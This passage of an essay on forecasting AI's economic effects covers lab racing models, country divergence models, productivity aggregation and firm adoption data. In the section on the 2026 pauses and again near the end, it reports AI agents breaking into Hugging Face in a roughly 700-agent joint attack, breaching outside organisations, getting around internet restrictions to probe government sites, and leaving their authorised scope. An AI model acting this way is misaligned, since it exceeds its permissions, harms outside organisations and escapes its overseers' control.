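Competition may also lead companies to take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed this with a small model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest score:

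score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

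s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

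The percentages are the chance of disaster, which rises with enmity and, in these examples, with the number of teams. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams learn about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to neglect safety. More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

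These percentages aren't estimates for the real industry, since nobody has measured μ or e. The model also has no dates, so although skipping precautions changes who finishes first, we can't calculate how much sooner they finish. Capabilities are fixed, so teams can't copy each other. There is only one race, whereas real companies release one model after another and can respond to a rival's accident.

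When all laboratories know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A laboratory should therefore be more willing to slow down when it is well ahead. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 has a similar condition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

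### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments after its models breached outside organisations during tests.

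If the other laboratories carry on at the same speed as before, the effect of one leader's pause on the best score follows a simple rule:

delay to the best score = the pause or the runner-up's lag, whichever is shorter

Suppose the runner-up is two months behind the leading laboratory. A two-week pause by the leader delays the record by two weeks, but a six-month pause delays it by only two months, because the runner-up then takes over. If the runner-up pauses too, the delay can be no longer than the third laboratory's lag behind the leader.

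At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 0.6 points on Epoch AI's index. Two editions of the index differ by 0.4 points for the same OpenAI model, so a pause that short is unlikely to be visible in the data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored 167, close to the existing trend. This is weak evidence that the August pauses had little effect on the industry's pace, and it is equally consistent with a small delay.

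The rule changes if rivals depend on the leader. In the copying example above, the follower was 9 points behind. If the leader stopped altogether, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need about nine months to catch up instead of seven. After that, the record would rise by 9 points a year rather than 15. Rivals could also speed up and shorten the delay, for instance by hiring the paused company's staff or renting its idle chips.

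In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meanwhile, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so the best public score could keep rising while OpenAI's did not change.

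However, the laboratories may not stay independent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that it needed to. If the leading companies slowed down together, the delay could last longer than the runner-up's lag behind the leader.

The AI Futures Project's published dates don't cover this possibility, because all of its forecasts since the second-quarter update assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The new version of its model does simulate the leader's training runs explicitly, partly so that users can study policies that restrict compute. Users could represent a pause as a cut in the leader's compute, but they would have to decide separately whether another company had taken the lead in the meantime.

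## What changes when countries differ?

The five leading developers compared above are all American, and most people live in countries that will buy or copy AI rather than develop it. To forecast how AI will affect incomes there, a modeller has to specify how it reaches those countries. Three models do this in very different ways, but in the main results of all three, rich countries gain more than poor ones. The gap widens by less than 3% over ten years in one model and more than fourfold over twenty-five years in another.

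### Robots go where wages are high

The simplest model has two regions. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave an advanced region and a developing one the same equation:

output = total factor productivity × (ordinary capital)^0.35 × (labour and robots combined)^0.65

"Robots" here means any capital that does workers' jobs, including software. The regions differ only in total factor productivity, which is about a fifth as high in the developing region. Alonso and colleagues chose this gap so that output per person is 15 times as high in the advanced region, matching the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. They also assumed that robots earn 4% of income in the advanced region at the start.

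Firms then choose how many robots to use, and the result depends on σ, which measures how easily robots replace workers:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

Wages in the advanced region are about 14 times as high. If σ is 3, that region has about 14^3, or 2,800, times as many robots per worker. The economists then doubled the productivity of robots everywhere. The table shows solutions to the model's long-run equations for three values of σ.

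| σ | Robots' share of income at the start, developing region | Rise in output, advanced | Rise in output, developing | Output gap afterwards (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 15% | 0.9% | 17 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 39% | 0.15% | 21 |

Both regions get the same invention at the same time. Wages are low in the developing region, so it hardly uses robots and gains almost nothing when σ is 3.

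So a lot depends on σ, and the evidence for a high value is thin and comes from factory robots, not AI. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher wage went with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker, which suggests a σ of roughly 1.65. When Alonso and colleagues compared changes over time, they got about 3, but only after leaving out Iran, Argentina and Greece, where wages had collapsed. With those three included, the estimate was barely above 1, which would mean almost no divergence.

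In the model, the gap can also widen through capital flows. More productive robots make investment especially profitable in the advanced region, so savers in the developing region lend their money abroad. If σ is 3, the developing region's own capital stock shrinks and its output falls for a time. Wages fall at first in both regions and take longer to recover in the developing one. Closing the border to capital prevents most of this, but the developing region then earns no interest on foreign robots and so loses almost all of its long-run gain in consumption. The policy therefore looks good if judged by output but not if judged by long-run consumption.

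In a more detailed version, robots replace only unskilled workers, and the developing region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. Robots lower the world price of those goods, and the region's output can fall permanently. Alonso and colleagues mention in a footnote that this price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead. That possibility matters more now than it did in 2020, because current AI is much better at writing code and drafting contracts than at picking fruit. A country that sells crops and clothing and buys software and legal advice could then buy more imports with the same exports.

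### Eight regions and three multipliers

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used a much larger IMF model. It has eight regions that trade with one another, and each has three sectors: services and other output that people rarely trade across borders, ordinary traded goods, and traded industries with many jobs that AI could affect, such as finance and computing. AI enters as a rise in productivity. Relative to the United States, a region's gain is

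productivity gain = US gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it and low-income countries score about 0.35. Access is 1 for every region in the main scenario, which means they can all obtain the same AI.

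The size of the US gain is an assumption. Published estimates of the gain over ten years range from 0.7%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to a median of 6.8%, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Cerutti and colleagues used 1.5% and 4.3%. After ten years, world output is 1.3% higher than it would have been without AI if the US gain is 1.5%, and nearly 4% higher if it is 4.3%. The table gives the results for the 4.3% assumption.

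| Region | Share of world output | Gain in output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% |

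China is well prepared but employs many people in manufacturing, where the model assumes AI helps less. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may understate China's gain if AI also improves its factory robots.

Low-income countries gain half as much output as the United States, although their productivity gain is at most about two fifths as large in any sector. The part of the output gain that productivity doesn't explain must come from other parts of the model, such as trade and investment, which eight unconnected national models would not capture.

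This divergence is small. If an American produces 15 times as much as someone in a low-income country, these gains raise the ratio to about 15.4. A low-income country could offset that by growing a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for some other reason. All the gains are relative to a world without AI, so we can't use the model to tell whether poor countries are catching up overall.

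Capital also flows differently here than in the two-region model. AI raises American productivity a lot in services such as health care and education, so these services become cheaper relative to traded goods and the dollar loses some value. American exports rise by enough to outweigh the extra investment at home, and the current accounts of the advanced economies improve. In the two-region model of Alonso and colleagues, the developing region runs the surplus and finances investment in the rich one.

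### Ten years behind the frontier

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models a far larger shock. It divides the world into a frontier, which includes China, and a bloc of 5.4 billion people in other low- and middle-income countries, whose output averages $4,200 per person. In the central scenario, machines take over every remaining human task at the frontier within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. The 18% comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's theoretical scenario of full automation and is not estimated from data.

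Firms give a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but poorer countries have cheaper labour, and they pay more to finance machines and keep them running. They therefore automate each task later:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log2(cost disadvantage)

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Latham-Proença's essay on the model, describes a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. The worker costs $65,000 a year in Seattle but $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it becomes worth buying in Lilongwe about 15 years later than in Seattle. If it takes three workers in Lilongwe to match the robot, perhaps because they have worse equipment, they cost $6,000 together and the lag falls to about ten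 years, Latham-Proença's central value.

The poorer bloc eventually gets the same boost to its growth rate as the frontier, but ten years later. By then the boost has been compounding elsewhere:

income without the lag / income with the lag = e^(boost × lag)

With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, the ratio is e^1.6, or almost 5. It compares two possible futures for the same poor countries. The gap between these countries and the frontier widens by less, a factor of about 4.4 over 25 years, because the model assumes that the poorer bloc would grow half a percentage point faster than the frontier without AI.

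But the poorer bloc still does very well on average. With the lag, its income per person after 25 years is about 5.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.9 times without any AI boost.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The models differ mainly in how much AI adds to growth. The next table applies Latham-Proença's formula to different growth rates at the frontier, starting from 2%. Each figure is the final ratio of income without the lag to income with it.

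| Frontier growth after the takeoff | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 7.7% (half of remaining tasks automated) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12.1% (three quarters automated) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all automated) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

The first row is close to the larger gain that Cerutti and colleagues considered for the United States, about half a percentage point a year. With a boost that small, even a twenty-year lag lowers poorer countries' income by only about a tenth. Most of the difference between the mild divergence predicted by the IMF and the dramatic divergence predicted by Coefficient Giving therefore comes from their forecasts for the frontier, not from how they treat poor countries.

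A long lag is also hard to reconcile with a very fast takeoff. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the takeoff and the lag would both be half as long, and the final ratio would be 2.2 rather than 5.

The models also make different assumptions about how AI reaches each country.

| | Alonso and colleagues | Cerutti and colleagues | Latham-Proença |
|---|---|---|---|
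| Access to AI | Equal | Equal, or halved for poorer regions in one scenario | Equal, but costlier to use in poorer countries |
| Work that AI does | All labour, or only unskilled labour | Varies with each region's jobs | Nearly all work, including physical work |
| Capital flows | Towards the rich region | Current accounts of rich regions improve | Left out |
| Adoption | Depends on wages | Depends on preparedness | Same path, ten years later |

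Changing just one of these assumptions can stop the divergence. When σ is 1, the two regions in Alonso and colleagues' model gain equally. Latham-Proença accepts that his argument matters much less if AI can't automate physical work, because poorer countries could then specialise in physical goods for export. The gap in his model would also close if the boost to growth were temporary, because the poorer bloc would still be receiving it after the frontier had slowed down.

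None of the three models includes governments that react to each other, whereas RICE does for climate policy. A country that falls behind can't respond by subsidising robots or taxing imported AI services unless the modeller enters that policy by hand.

### Have past technologies followed a fixed lag?

Latham-Proença bases the ten-year lag mainly on a 2018 study by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who estimated how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries by measuring the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. Rich countries also have to wait for an invention to arrive, so the relevant lag is the difference between fast and slow adopters.

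| Technology | Fast adopters (10th percentile) | Slow adopters (90th percentile) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Personal computers | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has become much shorter over the past two centuries. It averaged 42 years across all 25 technologies but only 6 for the internet. A lag of six to eight years therefore looks reasonable for AI, though chatbots have probably arrived sooner, since in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one.

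Comin and Mestieri also estimated how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Non-Western countries averaged 47% of the Western level, and this gap has widened, especially for recent technologies. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this gap.

Latham-Proença allows for this by adding a few years to the lag, but he points out that a permanent shortfall behaves differently from a delay. A country that is ten years late reaches the frontier's level of automation in the end. If it only ever automated 47% of the remaining tasks, its growth rate would rise by about 5 percentage points instead of 16. The gap would never stop widening, and would double every six and a half years or so. (This is a crude use of the 47%, which measures how much people use a technology, not what share of tasks it does.)

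Rasmus Andersen, who wrote an atlas of growth under advanced AI, raised the same problem in comments on a draft of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay includes the exchange. Andersen argued that many poorer countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. The few countries that did catch up began by using low wages to sell goods abroad, and AI might prevent others from doing the same by automating the low-wage work. Latham-Proença replied that assuming a pure lag is probably too optimistic, and that a lower ceiling for poor countries would strengthen his case for helping them adopt AI faster.

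That is true of his policy conclusion, but it means the fixed lag fails as a forecast for the countries that matter most to that conclusion. I would trust a ten-year lag more for Malaysia, which scores 0.63 on the IMF's preparedness index, than for Cameroon, which scores 0.34.

In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) also treat countries below a certain level of human capital as a separate case. They recommend reducing the costs of learning to use AI and putting it to work, rather than only widening access. If there is such a threshold, the length of the lag depends on when a country crosses it.

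Current data on AI use can't show whether poorer countries are only behind in adopting AI or will end up using it less. Latham-Proença cites a 2026 IMF analysis of activity on Windows devices, which found that people in poorer countries use language models substantially less. But if 30% of workers use AI in one country and 10% in another, the second country might be a few years behind on the same curve, or its adoption might level off at a third of the first country's level. Only later data could distinguish the two, and ChatGPT has existed for less than four years. Device data also count someone asking for advice on cryptocurrency in the same way as a firm automating its accounts, although only the second adds much to output.

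### Chips, power and export controls

All three models initially assume that every country has the same AI. In practice, the hardware is very unevenly distributed. According to Cerutti and colleagues, the United States, its partners and China have large chip industries and data centres, while many poorer countries have few advanced processors or large computing clusters. Ownership is even more concentrated, since five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute.

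A firm can rent computing power over the internet, so it can use AI without owning chips or having a data centre in its country. It then needs local electricity only for its ordinary computers. But it pays a world price. A subscription at $20 a month costs about 0.3% of American output per person, and nearly 6% of the $4,200 average in Latham-Proença's poorer bloc. Local power matters much more for robots, which need electricity where they work, and unreliable electricity is one reason automation is more expensive in his model.

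Governments can also restrict who buys the chips. In January 2025 the United States was reportedly planning to limit exports of advanced AI chips by country and by company. In May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the resulting rule. A forecast that assumed those limits were permanent would have been out of date within months.

A modeller can represent export controls as a loss or as a delay. Cerutti and colleagues chose a loss in their limited-access scenario, halving the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Output in those regions is about one percentage point lower than in the main scenario, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. The halving is an assumption, not an estimate of what any actual restriction would do.

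In Latham-Proença's model, controls that doubled the cost of machines would instead lengthen the lag by three years, the time that cost takes to halve. A complete and lasting ban would cause a permanent loss in either model.

China's experience gives some support for treating controls as a delay. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a competitive model with less computing power than its rivals used, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on some tests. Cerutti and colleagues see this as a sign that poorer countries might skip a stage too, as Kenya did when M-Pesa brought banking to phones without bank branches. But with few chips, training one good model is much easier than running it for a billion people.

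The limited-access scenario leaves China with full access, which is odd because its developers already have to work around export controls. If China lost about a third of its gain, as the restricted regions do, world output would fall by a further 0.2 percentage points, about as much as all the other regions' losses combined.

### World growth and most people's incomes

Dividing the world into countries changes a forecast of world output very little. In Cerutti and colleagues' results, low-income countries produce 1.5% of world output, so if they gained nothing from AI, world output would be only 0.04 percentage points lower.

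The same is true of Latham-Proença's much larger boost. His poorer bloc produces about a fifth of world output. Suppose the other four fifths grow like the frontier and populations stay constant.

| After 25 years | Everyone adopts at once | Poorer bloc adopts ten years late |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 23 times its starting level | 19 times |
| Income per person in the poorer bloc | 26 times | 5.2 times |

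The lag lowers world output by 18%, and average annual growth by less than one percentage point. An aggregate model that ignored the lag would therefore forecast world growth fairly well, but it would overstate the average income of 5.4 billion people fivefold. By the end, the frontier produces about 94% of world output, so the world total contains almost no information about the rest of the world.

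Forecasting most people's incomes also requires accounting for differences within countries. In Latham-Proença's production function, if markets are competitive, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. In his central scenario, machines do every task in the poorer bloc by year 25, so wages make up none of its income, even though income per person has risen 5.2-fold. A family that owned no machines, land or shares would need some other source of income. Latham-Proença notes that his model leaves out distribution within countries.

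The two-region model gives a milder version of this result. When robots easily replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages can fall permanently even though output per person rises. These wages fall further in the advanced region because it installs more robots, although the average person there could still gain more than the average person in the poorer region.

Governments can offset some of this through taxes and transfers. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, conclude that redistribution can ease the pressure but reduces efficiency, by an amount that depends on a country's public finances and the age of its population. Alonso and colleagues consider large transfers between countries much less plausible than transfers within them. In the 25-year example, doubling the poorer bloc's income would take about 6% of the frontier's output, almost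 nine times the 0.7% of national income that the United Nations asks rich countries to give in aid.

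## What changes when firms use AI unevenly?

The country models above mostly treat the firms within an industry as alike, but real firms differ a great deal. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI, compared with 45% of firms in the information sector. Even a firm that uses AI heavily may speed up only part of its work. To forecast total output, an economist has to add up gains that are large in some firms and tasks and close to zero in others.

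### Adding up small gains

The usual method comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

growth in total factor productivity = sum over all producers of (sales / GDP) × productivity gain

Under Hulten's theorem, if an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity rises by 1%, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.04%. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices show what each product is worth to its buyers. A small saving of labour or materials then frees resources worth what the industry was paying for them. The calculation includes sales to other firms, so it counts carmakers' benefit from cheaper steel.

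Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of this rule to tasks instead of industries:

productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

He put 19.9% of work in the exposed group and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that, which gives 4.6% of all work. Experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. (An April 2024 draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted, gave 0.71%, and some commentators still use that figure.)

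Acemoglu considers even this an upper limit. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing, and he expects smaller savings where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

### Are Acemoglu's inputs too low?

The theorem itself doesn't make the estimate small. Aghion and Bunel used it too, but they read the evidence on tasks more optimistically and got the 6.8% mentioned earlier, ten times as much. It isn't hard to see how. If half of all work were exposed, firms found AI worthwhile for 60% of that, and the average saving were 23%, the gain over ten years would be 6.9%. (These inputs are only an illustration, not Aghion and Bunel's own.)

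The 23% for profitable use is probably the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system. Firms can now rent a general language model for a monthly fee and share the cost of development with millions of other customers. Yu and colleagues cite the same vision research as evidence that most uses of AI are unattractive to a firm that has to build its own model.

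His division between easy and hard tasks is also open to question. AI Frontiers contrasts it with the economist Anton Korinek's view that tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will gradually master harder ones. AI systems have passed medical licensing and bar exams, which supports Korinek, but passing an exam is very different from treating patients. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' pay doesn't, AI is still mostly doing the easy tasks.

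Acemoglu's estimate leaves out some possible benefits. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, list four ways AI can affect production in his framework: it can take over tasks, help people with tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His estimate includes only the first two. Faster scientific research would bring benefits beyond these four, and those benefits could keep growing after the ten-year period.

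### A job with two stages

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. To see what goes wrong with large ones, take a job with two stages that each last an hour, such as writing a program and testing it. AI makes the writing ten times faster. The job now takes 66 minutes instead of 120, so it speeds up 1.8 times. Averaging the speeds of the two stages, 10 and 1, would give 5.5 times. In general,

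speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (sum of each stage's original share of the time / its own speed-up)

Even if writing became instantaneous, the job would only be twice as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

An economy is usually more flexible than this, because people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of everything else. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, derived a formula that covers both cases. For two industries of equal size, one of which becomes ten times as productive, it is

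output multiplied by = (½ × 10^(θ − 1) + ½)^(1/(θ − 1))

Here θ measures how easily buyers substitute one product for the other, and workers can move freely between the industries.

| θ | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 (buyers need both in fixed proportions) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 (shares of spending never change) | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8.4 |

Hulten's rule, applied with logarithms, gives 3.2 in every row because it uses the shares from before the change. If θ is below 1, the improved industry's price falls faster than its sales volume rises, so its share of spending shrinks and further improvements are worth less. If θ is above 1, its share grows and further improvements are worth more.

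Allowing for changing shares matters much less when gains are small. If θ is 0.5, it lowers Acemoglu's estimate by only about 0.03 percentage points. But if the same 4.6% of work became ten times as productive, Hulten's rule would give a gain of 11%, while the formula with changing shares would give 6.6%. So Acemoglu's dispute with Aghion and Bunel is mainly about inputs, but the choice of formula becomes important in forecasts of transformative AI.

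Links between industries make the errors larger. Walmart and American electricity producers both have sales of about 4% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that a 50% fall in the productivity of either would be equally harmful. Shoppers could go to other stores, but most factories and offices can't operate without electricity. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi found that the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, and that allowing for the rise in oil's share of spending raises the loss to 0.61%.

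Over longer periods the same mechanism slows growth, because spending moves towards industries that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced American productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. If AI makes software very cheap and hardly changes nursing, nursing will take up more of the economy and software less.

Slower stages of software development may already be holding back the gains from faster coding. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding had taken up about 36% of the work.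 That share is plausible, although more activity isn't the same as more speed, and some of the extra code may never have been worth releasing.

### How many firms use AI?

The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on what the survey asks. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and 10% said yes. In November it began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounting. By late April 2026, 19.8% said yes.

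The new wording of the question probably explains most of the jump between the two series, which if joined would imply that adoption doubled in six months. On the old question, adoption had risen by only 4 percentage points in the previous year and 2.3 points in the year before that. The later figures are easier to interpret because they all use one question. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) give figures that show a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months.

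Large firms use AI more. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Yu and colleagues tried to measure how deeply firms use AI from the annual reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, filed with the securities regulator between 2016 and 2025. Companies can face penalties for false statements in these reports, which should discourage exaggeration. The researchers used a language model to score each firm, based on the passages about AI, from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and finances).

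| Measure | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census, producing goods and services, October 2025 | All sizes | 10% |
| Census, any business function, April 2026 | All sizes | 19.8% |
| Census, any business function, March 2026 | 250 or more employees | 35.3% |
| McKinsey, scaling up agents, 2026 | Revenue above $1 billion | 40% |
| Yu and colleagues, score of 4 or 5, 2025 | S&P 500 | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues, score of 5, 2025 | S&P 500 | 11% |

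The share scoring 4 or 5 was only 5% in 2022. Technology companies account for two thirds of the firms with the top score. That works out at roughly 37 of the 76 technology companies, or about half, but only about 4% of the rest. (In one place the paper applies the two thirds to everyone scoring 4 or 5. This would mean about 70 technology companies, which contradicts its own figure that 62% of them scored that high.)

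The scores also mix firms that use AI in their own work with firms that supply it. A firm can score 5 because it sells AI or builds it into its products, even if its own staff work much as before. This probably makes technology firms look like more advanced users of AI than they are.

Profit margins followed a J-curve. They fell at first as firms took up AI but were higher among the firms that used it most. Revenue per employee showed no significant relationship with AI use. Yu and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and profitable firms may be better able to afford AI. Still, if AI were already making its heaviest users several times as productive, one would expect those firms to have at least somewhat higher revenue per employee.

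### A model with 97 occupations

Lennox and Dixon let AI use vary between tasks. Their model of the Australian economy has 45 industries and 97 occupations, and each occupation covers a wide range of tasks. For each task, a firm chooses the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI and no worker. In GATE, by contrast, what AI can automate depends on the size of the largest training run.

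The size of AI's benefit varies from task to task. Without the competing method and with free AI services, the model sets

share of tasks where AI raises productivity at least x-fold = 1 − exp(−c / x^α)

The constant c comes from ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. On average, AI could help workers with about 64% of their tasks, which corresponds to a c of about 1.02. But the ratings don't measure how much it would help. That depends on α, and there is little evidence about its value. Lennox and Dixon set α to 5 and test values from 3 to 7.

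| α | Tasks where AI helps at all | Tasks where AI at least doubles productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 5 | 64% | 3% |
| 7 | 64% | 0.8% |

All three rows have the same average exposure, but in Lennox and Dixon's simulations the gain in GDP is roughly twice as large when α is 3 as when it is 7. For a forecaster, α is therefore more important than the share of tasks AI can help with.

In the main simulation, workers use AI in 46.7% of tasks and equipment takes over another 9.1%. After about two decades, GDP is 29.8% higher than without AI. About 10 percentage points of this come directly from doing tasks more productively, and nearly all the rest comes from firms buying more equipment and buildings. Paying for that capital leaves less for consumption, which rises by only 16.2%.

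The direct gain alone is about fifteen times Acemoglu's. Lennox and Dixon allow twice as much time and assume firms use AI wherever it is cheapest, without delays from regulation or reorganisation. Their result describes an economy that has finished adopting AI and doesn't indicate when that will happen.

AI affects industries differently because people do different jobs in them. It automates clerical work most, while managers and professionals mainly use it as an assistant. Some consumer services become much more productive, but demand for them grows slowly, so workers move to industries where AI helps less. This is Baumol's cost disease, but the effect is modest because the occupations exposed to AI are spread fairly evenly across the economy.

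Despite this detail, the model includes no differences between firms in the same industry. Every insurer responds to AI in the same way, so none can use it to take customers from another.

### Firms made of people and AI

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) instead models competing firms, which people and copies of an AI system form alone or together. A firm's output depends on its members' skills and how well they coordinate.

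Their worked example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The firm needs both skills, and its competence is

competence = 2 / (1 / average coding skill + 1 / average writing skill)

This is the same formula as for the two-stage job. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is also 5. A team of specialists can therefore outperform an AI system that is better than each of them working alone.

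Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but their members spend more time keeping each other informed. In the example,

best number of members = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is six members. At 0.9 it would be 16 or 17, and at 0.96 about 43. Once the score reaches 1, there is no best size, and one giant firm can take over the market if the market is large enough.

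AI can then displace people gradually or suddenly. In one simulation, a firm employs people alongside AI, and as the AI gets better at coding and writing, the firm gradually reduces its specialists from about 4.6 to none. In the other, AI's skills stay the same but its coordination improves. Employment doesn't change until its coordination score reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero.

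The drop is sudden partly because the example is simple. The model compares equilibria, so it leaves out contracts that take time to expire and customers who are slow to switch. If different industries reached the threshold in different years, total employment would fall in steps. Imas and colleagues describe these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

Imas and colleagues think current AI is still poor at coordinating. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, though those tests date from 2025. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues count it as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing what they had been asked. But about 700 of them carried out a joint attack, which suggests that agents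 can coordinate on some things.

### Could a few firms overtake the average?

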